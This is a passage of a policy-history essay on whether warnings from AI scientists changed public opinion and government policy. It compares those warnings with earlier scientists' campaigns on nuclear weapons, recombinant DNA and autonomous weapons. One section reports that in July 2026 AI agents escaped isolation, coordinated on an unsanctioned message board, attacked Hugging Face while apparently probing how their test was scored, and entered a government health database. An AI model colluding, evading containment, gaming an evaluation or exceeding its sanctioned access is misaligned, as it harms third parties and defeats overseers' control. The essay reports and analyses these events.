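Researchers can study how the warnings have changed opinion and policy so far, though nobody can yet check whether Hinton is right about extinction. They can measure effects on public opinion through experiments in which some people hear a warning and others do not. Effects on governments are harder to measure because nobody can observe what governments would have done in 2023 without the open letters. The evidence on policy comes from dates, documents and officials' own accounts of why they acted.

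### Before-and-after tests

In early 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested news items on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then watched a video or read an article and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also ranked possible causes of extinction. Depending on the news item, between 26% and 64% of them moved AI up the list or named it for the first time.

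These figures probably overstate the effect. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can guess what the researchers hope to hear. In one of its measures, the Observatory counted any rise in a participant's estimate as success and any fall as no effect, so random changes of mind would have looked like persuasion. It did not check whether the effect lasted, relying instead on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects do.

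Readers of the summary disagreed about whether a famous scientist had helped. One credited the success of a CNN video to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appears in it. Another replied that most of the video is an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mainly about Hawking had not done especially well. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, because an item from The Economist had raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the items also differed in content and length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the messenger.

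The Harvard event of March 2026 used the same before-and-after design, with an audience that was already worried when it arrived. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. How much people's estimates changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

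| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started from similar estimates, so a high starting point does not explain why the well-informed did not change theirs. They had probably already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall among the experts means very little because it comes from two people. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and the results exclude anyone who disliked it enough to leave early. Still, if the pattern holds elsewhere, Hinton will have more effect by speaking to people who have never heard him than by speaking again to senators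 who have.

### Experiments on extinction headlines

The best evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

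Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effect is probably real but small, at least when people read only a few headlines.

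Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of significance, but the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. This answers the critics as far as the public is concerned, but the experiments did not test ministers or research funders, who have budgets to divide.

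A small rise in concern does not necessarily make anyone act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

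This method ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if all of them work. It does not show whether the extinction messages changed anyone's mind, or whether people who chose the jobs messages would have signed anything. The team also works for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI. But its finding is consistent with its data on internet searches. Few people looked up "AI regulation" after the pause letter or the extinction statement, but searches rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

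Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about work and children. This advice is awkward for Hinton and Bengio because it would take them away from the subject they know best. Neither has special knowledge of how chatbots affect teenagers, and Hinton has already misjudged the labour market for radiologists.

### Who gives the warning

None of these studies shows whether being an eminent scientist makes a speaker more effective. The closest experiment concerns AI's effects on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much, and attributed the text to a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

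| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People responded strongly to what the text said and hardly at all to who said it. The economists measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a significant difference to only one, the wish to own a fridge with AI in it. They cite an earlier study of home heating that reached the same conclusion.

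Applying this to Hinton would be rash. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions carried some scientific authority. The scientist was an unnamed researcher without a Nobel Prize or a story about leaving Google. People also depend more on the speaker when judging a claim about losing control of a future machine than when judging one about electricity use, which they have some basis to assess themselves.

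No published experiment seems to have varied who delivers a warning about AI catastrophe, so the belief that laureates are especially persuasive on AI risk, which every organiser of an open letter seems to hold, remains untested. Researchers could easily test it by giving people the same paragraph, attributed to Hinton, an unknown professor, the head of an AI company or nobody, and then asking about the danger and about licensing. Another group could also read LeCun's reply. By the standard power formula, each version would need about 1,600 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people to test six versions.

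### Four tests of influence on governments

A historian who wants to know whether scientists changed a policy can apply four tests, each of which can mislead:

- Timing. The decision has to come after the warning, and preferably soon after. But other things happen in the same weeks.
- Borrowed wording. Officials who repeat an unusual phrase have probably read it somewhere. They may have taken the phrase and nothing else.
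- Officials' own testimony. A minister may name the people who persuaded them. Politicians also cite experts to justify what they had already decided, as Haas observed.
- What would have happened anyway. If a government had planned the measure before the warning, the scientists can at most have hastened or altered it. This is the most important test, and the hardest to apply.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly, especially among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured it by the second survey. The researchers point to the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys but concede that they cannot rule out other influences, so the timing of the rise does not establish its cause.

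The scientists' warnings are one of those influences. The second survey opened on 9 May 2023, eight days after Hinton announced that he had left Google, and closed on 20 June, three weeks after the extinction statement of 30 May. ChatGPT and the warnings reached these officials in the same few months. If the polling organisation kept the date of each reply, comparing officials who answered just before the statement with those who answered just after would be a small but fairly clean test of its effect.

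### The UN and the EU in 2023

The pause letter failed by the measure its signers chose. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, wrote a year later that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow AI down. The extinction statement, which asked for less, has had more effect.

António Guterres spoke on 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the statement appeared. In the passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he repeated the signers' comparison with nuclear war and added, "We must take those warnings seriously." His response easily passes three of the tests because he spoke soon after the statement, borrowed its comparison, and gave the warnings as his reason.

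It is less clear that the statement led to the UN's advisory body on AI. Guterres had announced the body in his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, long before ChatGPT. It still did not exist three years later, so something in 2023 probably revived the plan, possibly the scientists' statement or the sudden fame of chatbots. Guterres appointed the body in October 2023, its members proposed an international scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in 2025. Bengio, who signed the statement, now co-chairs the panel. If the statement did speed up the advisory body's appointment, its most lasting effect may have been to help give him an official platform.

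Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, borrowed the statement's words even more directly, repeating its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). But the Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the Union would have had a law on AI without the statement. Bengio's influence on the details is easier to trace. In October 2024 the Commission chose him to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, where he could help settle what developers would have to do.

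### SB 1047 and the law that followed

California is a harder test because famous scientists took both sides. Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed SB 1047, and in an August 2024 letter they and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum. LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which AlexNet had its success in 2012. Ng argued that legislators should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models if they were responsible for other people's changes to them, and that universities would suffer most.

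The scientists' letter explains little of the support for the bill, which the legislature passed at the end of August. The state Senate had already approved an earlier version in May, by 32 votes to 1. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill, so any resemblance between the bill and the statement is better evidence of the organisation's work than of the signatories' authority.

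Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used where mistakes were dangerous. This is close to Ng's argument. Newsom announced the same day that Li would help the state develop better rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had cited Li when she opposed the bill in August. Judging by Newsom's objection and both politicians' reliance on Li, the bill's opponents had more influence than Hinton and Bengio.

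Li and Ng's opposition may not have been decisive. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. A governor whose state earns so much from the industry had enough reason to veto it. Li and Ng gave him a respectable scientific case for doing so. When experts of similar standing disagree in public, a politician can choose the side that suits him and still claim to have followed expert advice.

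In June 2025, a working group led by Li and two colleagues recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that the state collect reports of incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, reworked a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The largest developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The new law left out two of SB 1047's strictest requirements, that developers be able to shut a model down completely and that outsiders audit them every year.

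California probably would not have had either bill so soon without warnings of catastrophe, since both address rare and very large disasters. Hinton's side can claim some credit for putting that subject before legislators, but a group led by one of his opponents had more influence on what the law finally required.

### The break-in and the statements that followed

Scientists had been warning about loss of control for more than three years when, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

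The timetable of the next months makes the scientists' influence hard to separate from the effect of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Late July | Employees of AI companies petition the US government to help slow the industry |
| 21 September | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control; the UN's scientific panel publishes its account of the attack |
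| 22 September | Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI at the General Assembly |
| 23 September | The Security Council hears Bengio and three company chiefs |
| 28 September | Hinton, Bengio and company scientists warn of an intelligence explosion |
| 13 October | Some 400 scientists call for containment rules |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warns of a "dangerous tipping point" |

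Employees of AI companies acted before governments did, with a petition that Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported on 29 July. In September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These two counts cannot show when the change happened, but a count for September 2025 would help. If a hundred delegations were already talking about AI then, the attack did not put it on their agenda.

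Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that Finland and Norway led the 22-country declaration. Bengio's speech to the Council came two days after the declaration and the panel's brief came out on the same day, so neither can have prompted it. Earlier warnings or the attack could have. Aguirre called the week's speeches a "groundswell", but he runs the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned for this outcome. Twenty-two countries are about 11% of the UN's members, far below the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms start to spread on their own.

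Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council members alongside Bengio. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also briefed them and could describe the attack from the victim's side. On the same day, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A diplomat who left the meeting more worried might not know which of these was the reason.

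Neither the scientists nor the attack persuaded the United States. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasted his speech with those of other leaders. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This suggests that the shock of the incident was not enough by itself to produce support for international limits, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States and such support should have appeared there first. The administration did reach a narrow understanding with China about AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

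### What Burnham said had persuaded him

Burnham's statement of 30 November is the clearest case, because he explained where he got his view. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes that view to his conversations over the preceding days with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the statement. It does not mention Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

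The Institute had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, as writing that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up the work. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, and that clear proof might come only once the acceleration was under way.

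Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors had made almost the same argument two months earlier, and Stan (2026) summarised it in her headline, *The window for action may close*. De Zoete and Burnikell may have read the paper, or they may equally have reached their view independently, from the Institute's tests and its contacts with the companies. Burnham's term, "recursive self-improvement", has been common in the field for decades, so the wording does not prove that the paper had any influence.

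Events mattered too. Burnham told members of Parliament that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had probably involved AI tools. He also said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The attack is a poor argument for his main point, though, because criminals using AI as a tool are a different problem from AI that escapes everyone's control. Of the four guardrails he proposed, only the one about keeping AI out of the wrong hands directly addresses criminal use.

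By his own account, the campaigning scientists did not persuade Burnham. But the Institute that did is partly their achievement. The British government founded its forerunner, a taskforce on frontier AI, in 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, and put Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board. The scientists' largest effect on Burnham may well have come through the Institute, which other people now run. Neither his statement nor any test based on names would reveal that effect. It is not certain that the letters led to the taskforce, since ChatGPT had also alarmed ministers.

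### Events, and the warnings that came before them

The simplest account of 2026 is that an attack achieved in weeks what experts had failed to achieve in three years, and considerable evidence supports it. Governments that had signed nothing about human control in 2025 signed in September 2026. Search figures from August 2025 show a similar effect on a smaller scale, with one teenager's death raising public interest in regulation more than the signatures of hundreds of eminent people had.

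The attack also changed what the scientists asked for. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) describes their request for containment rules, which was far more practical than the ban on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio had supported a year before. Some of the experts' apparent influence on governments in late 2026 may therefore have come from scientists and ministers reacting to the same break-in.

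But the incident could be interpreted in different ways. LeCun saw it as a case of a leaky sandbox. An official who had never heard of loss of control could reasonably have treated the break-in as a serious but ordinary computer crime, and asked for better passwords and a prosecution. The 22 countries instead declared that AI must stay under human control. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about loss of control since 2023, and their warnings may have influenced the declaration, although agents that attack a company without orders might have made anyone think about control.

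Warnings and events can also strengthen each other, and then it is pointless to ask which did more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attack was ten times as likely if the scientists are right about the danger as if they are wrong. A minister who had listened to them and put the chance that they were right at 10% would now put it at about 53%, while one who had ignored them and put it at 1% would now put it at only about 9%. Only the first minister is likely to ask for a treaty, and without the attack that minister would have stayed at 10% and probably done little.

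This would explain why the same incident moved Finland and Norway but not the White House, where Trump had dismissed the warnings as hoaxes. Other explanations would fit as well, above all that the United States has the leading AI companies and so has more to lose from limits. Asking the Finnish and Norwegian diplomats when they started drafting their declaration would help to test these explanations. If a draft existed before July, the attack could have won it signatures but could not have inspired it.

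## When scientists' influence fades: nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and autonomous weapons

Before Hinton and Bengio, other scientists asked governments to limit technologies that came out of their own fields. Physicists did so with nuclear weapons and biologists with genetic engineering, and since 2015 AI researchers have campaigned for a ban on weapons that select their own targets. The physicists' campaign contributed to a treaty between the superpowers, but the campaign against autonomous weapons has produced more than a decade of talks but no treaty. Comparing these campaigns gives some idea of why governments listen to scientists only some of the time.

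### Cross's five conditions

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed the research that followed Haas's work on expert networks and gathered other scholars' findings about when such networks persuade governments. The findings come down to five conditions:

- The issue is uncertain and politically important, perhaps because it is new or because officials are unhappy with past policy.
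- The experts can reach the top decision-makers and anticipate what other participants want.
- Their aims fit the norms of existing institutions, and they can cite respected figures, preferably about nature rather than society.
- They get involved early or at a technical stage, when they can shape the terms of the debate.
- They are more united and surer of their aims than their rivals, and they share professional standards and status.

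Most of the evidence comes from single case studies, many of them about the environment or the European Union. Anthony Zito, who studied European policy on acid rain, admitted that he had chosen an easy case.

Cross doubts that more uncertainty means more influence. Officials may consult experts more often after a crisis, but they do not necessarily follow the advice more often. She thinks a group's influence depends most on its unity, which she would measure by how it selects and trains its members, how often they meet face to face, and how far they share professional norms and a common culture. When governments order senior EU military officials to oppose an existing consensus, she writes, many of the officials stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

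She uses cholera to show how disagreement among scientists can delay regulation. Scientists long disputed whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and governments agreed on international sanitary rules only after the dispute ended in the late 1890s.

Some scholars expect experts to lose influence once governments have adopted their idea, as happened to the specialists who got services such as banking included in world trade talks. Cross thinks a united group can last longer by moving on to new issues. Ronald Krebs, a critic she answers, makes the more basic objection that leaders take experts' advice on technical details but rarely on the main questions of international politics. Cross replies that many experts work inside governments, where they easily get a hearing.

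### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed first demonstrating it to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of the weapon, and that the Soviet Union could build its own bomb within a few years.

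The Franck Report came too late, ten days after a committee advising the president had recommended using the bomb without warning. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the Secretary of War. Officials then consulted four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Four years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb, much as Franck's group had predicted.

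After the war, atomic scientists had more success with the narrower question of who should run atomic research in the United States. They lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought gave the army too much power, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. Oppenheimer also helped write a plan for an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities, but the American government took a stricter version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it.

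Governments could also withdraw a scientist's access. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other official advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined both his past friendships with Communists and his advice on the bomb.

The scientists' most famous appeal had little direct effect. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. Its eleven signers, most of them Nobel laureates, urged governments to recognise that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully. No government disarmed in response. But the signers had also called for a conference of scientists, and 22 people from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 in the Canadian village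 of Pugwash. The meetings continued for decades and let American and Soviet scientists with government contacts privately discuss problems such as detecting nuclear tests. They probably contributed to the test ban treaty of 1963.

The atomic experts' clearest success was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two superpowers agreed to limit their defences against missiles. American strategists had reasoned that such defences would start an arms race. If a defence could stop half of a rival's 1,000 missiles, the rival could restore the threat by building 1,000 more. A country that felt protected might also be more tempted to strike first.

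Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to the American experts who developed these theories. Nobody had fought a nuclear war with missiles, so leaders had no experience and relied on abstract models, which looked scientific. The American government chose the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas gradually spread to the Soviet Union. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it.

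The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for Hinton and Bengio, because experts persuaded two hostile governments to prepare for something that had never happened. Adler describes these experts as several factions that agreed on some things and opposed the same rivals, so a community may need less agreement than Cross's emphasis on unity suggests. But the treaty also spared both governments an expensive race that neither was sure of winning. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states' missiles.

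### Biologists who could bind themselves

Biologists had an easier task in 1974, because the work they wanted to stop was largely their own. They had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July eleven prominent researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until they had discussed the risks. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

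About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. The safest experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous still had to wait. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. A session in which lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident helped make participants take the risks more seriously.

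In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the recommendations. It relaxed them over the next few years as the feared harm did not appear.

Nearly all of Cross's conditions held. The technique was new, and Berg's group had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences. The organisers kept the discussion technical by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. They also had an advantage that is not among the five conditions, because a fairly small number of researchers could carry out the decision themselves. Anyone who ignored it risked losing an NIH grant and the respect of colleagues. Most worked in universities and public institutes, and companies had little money at stake. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was not in business until 1976.

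By comparison, Bengio could have stopped his own research on the day he signed the 2023 pause letter without delaying any company's next model. No grant-maker could punish a company that carried on, and a company that stopped might have lost customers.

Even the biologists soon lost control of the decision. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there until a panel of residents had reviewed them.

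### The campaign against autonomous weapons

AI researchers began their own arms control campaign well before most of them worried about losing control of AI. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Russell described what followed in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022.

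In 2015 he addressed diplomats in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. He told them that all the component technologies for autonomous weapons already existed. His colleagues in robotics thought a working weapon was at most 18 months away, while campaigners were still saying it would take 20 to 30 years.

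Russell doubted that moral arguments alone would move the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that tiny armed drones would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, because a shipping container might hold a million of them and nobody would have to steer them. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his speech, but the Americans and the British did not.

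That July, Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban. 4,667 AI researchers signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The field was therefore far more united about autonomous weapons than it is about superintelligence. In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones that millions of people watched. When he presented it in Geneva, the Russian ambassador called it science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer had already unveiled an armed drone, the Kargu. According to a UN report, it hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

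Russell took an earlier campaign against biological weapons as his model. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. An international ban followed. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could copy, so it had good reason to keep others from getting a cheap alternative. But American officials seem to think the United States can stay ahead in autonomous weapons.

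In 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. One idea was to ban only the smallest weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. The precedent was an 1868 declaration that banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing because it would rule out swarms, but that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill. By 2022 he judged that advocacy, publicity and small expert meetings had all achieved little.

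Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, blame part of the failure on the campaign's strategy, which copied the successful campaigns against land mines and blinding lasers. Sauer belongs to a group of academics who want robot weapons controlled, so this is criticism from an ally. He and Rosert point out that a land mine is an object that anyone can recognise, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. There were also no characteristic injuries to photograph, and the phrase "killer robots" made the danger sound futuristic. They recommended three changes:

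- Campaigners should argue mainly that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. They had relied on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which better technology may make untrue.
- They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, which would avoid having to define a category of banned weapons.
- They should press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which its rules allow, although its members by tradition require consensus.

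Russell also came to regard the emphasis on accidental attacks on civilians as a mistake, but he replaced it with an argument about security. An argument about dignity may work better with the public, but the public does not negotiate treaties. A general who expects an enemy to use autonomous weapons is more likely to listen to Russell's argument, although it has not worked either.

Events in November 2026 suggest that the voting rule mattered more than the choice of argument. Before a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, seven countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding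 agreement by the middle of the week. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but gives unusually precise details. Supporters began with a legally binding protocol. By two in the morning, they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument that might not bind anyone but would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all these words. An hour and a half later they were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be optional.

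The 98 states that support a treaty make up about half the members of the United Nations, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms tend to spread. But supporting a treaty in a speech is easier than adopting one, and the states holding out are among those that build the weapons. The campaign against land mines got around similar opposition by leaving the CCW for separate talks that could decide by a two-thirds majority. Løvold thinks supporters of the new treaty must now do the same. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early for that, because only 30 states wanted a ban and no influential country was leading them. Support has since grown, but a treaty without the United States and Russia would have to work mainly by stigmatising the weapons, as the land mine treaty did.

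### Who has to give something up

The table compares these campaigns with the present one. The judgements about access and agreement are rough.

| Campaign | Experts' access | Agreement among experts | Who had to give something up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | Poor | More senior scientists disagreed | A government at war | None |
| Limits on missile defence, to 1972 | Very good | Factions with common ground | Both superpowers, about equally | A treaty that lasted 30 years |
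| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Very good | Good, with some dissent | Mainly the scientists themselves | A moratorium, then safety rules |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2015 | Good in Geneva, weak where it mattered | Very good | Military powers that expect an advantage | More talks |
| Limits on frontier AI, since 2023 | Good in many capitals | Poor on the size of the danger | Leading companies and their home countries | Some laws, voluntary promises and declarations |

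Agreement among experts does not explain the results well. AI researchers were more united about autonomous weapons than the strategists were about missile defence, yet they achieved much less. A better explanation is who had to give something up. Scientists succeeded when they could make the sacrifice themselves, or when each government thought a limit would serve its own security. Cross allows for this, suggesting that experts will find it harder to persuade a government when a change of policy is expensive. Five famous cases cannot settle the matter, because anyone looking for a pattern in so few will probably find one, even if it is only a coincidence.

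### Belfield's forecast

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk applied Cross's conditions to AI researchers in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), before most of the present campaign began. He found most of the conditions favourable because researchers knew ministers and executives, had got involved early, and shared a culture built on the same few conferences and free online publishing.

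AI researchers also had bargaining power, because companies could not easily replace them. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were not enough of them. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

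Employees and researchers had already used this power successfully. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Two months later, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield compared the employees to a third player with a veto, whom managers and the government had overlooked. Also in 2018, 50 researchers refused to work with a South Korean university that they suspected of developing autonomous weapons, and the university promised not to develop them.

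He expected the issue to become less novel and more political, and the terms of debate to harden. "The window of influence may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close", he wrote. His main doubts were whether researchers would stay scarce and united.

The first part of the forecast has been only partly right, because AI became more political but did not lose its novelty. ChatGPT, and later the break-ins of 2026, raised new questions that officials took back to the scientists. Belfield had allowed for this, noting that sudden advances might keep creating new policy problems.

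He was right to worry about unity. Hinton and LeCun both signed the letter on autonomous weapons, but they now publicly disagree about the larger danger from advanced AI. The field has also outgrown the small conferences that once united it.

The employees' veto has weakened most. Google responded to the Maven protest by promising not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The best researchers were still scarce, and Meta was reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million to change jobs that summer. But very high pay, much of it in shares, also makes resigning more expensive. Belfield expected new graduates to be the main threat to researchers' bargaining power and did not consider that AI might do the research. If OpenAI is right that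 this could happen soon, the companies will have much less reason to fear a walkout.

### Institutes, rivals and presidents

Governments now have their own AI experts, so they depend less on Hinton and Bengio. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped persuade Andy Burnham. By Cross's definition, experts inside a government can belong to the same community as those outside it, and they usually have better access, so this change need not mean that the scientists' influence is fading.

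But independent scientists remain useful because they can campaign more freely than government experts, whose instructions ministers can change. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that put more weight on American competitiveness.

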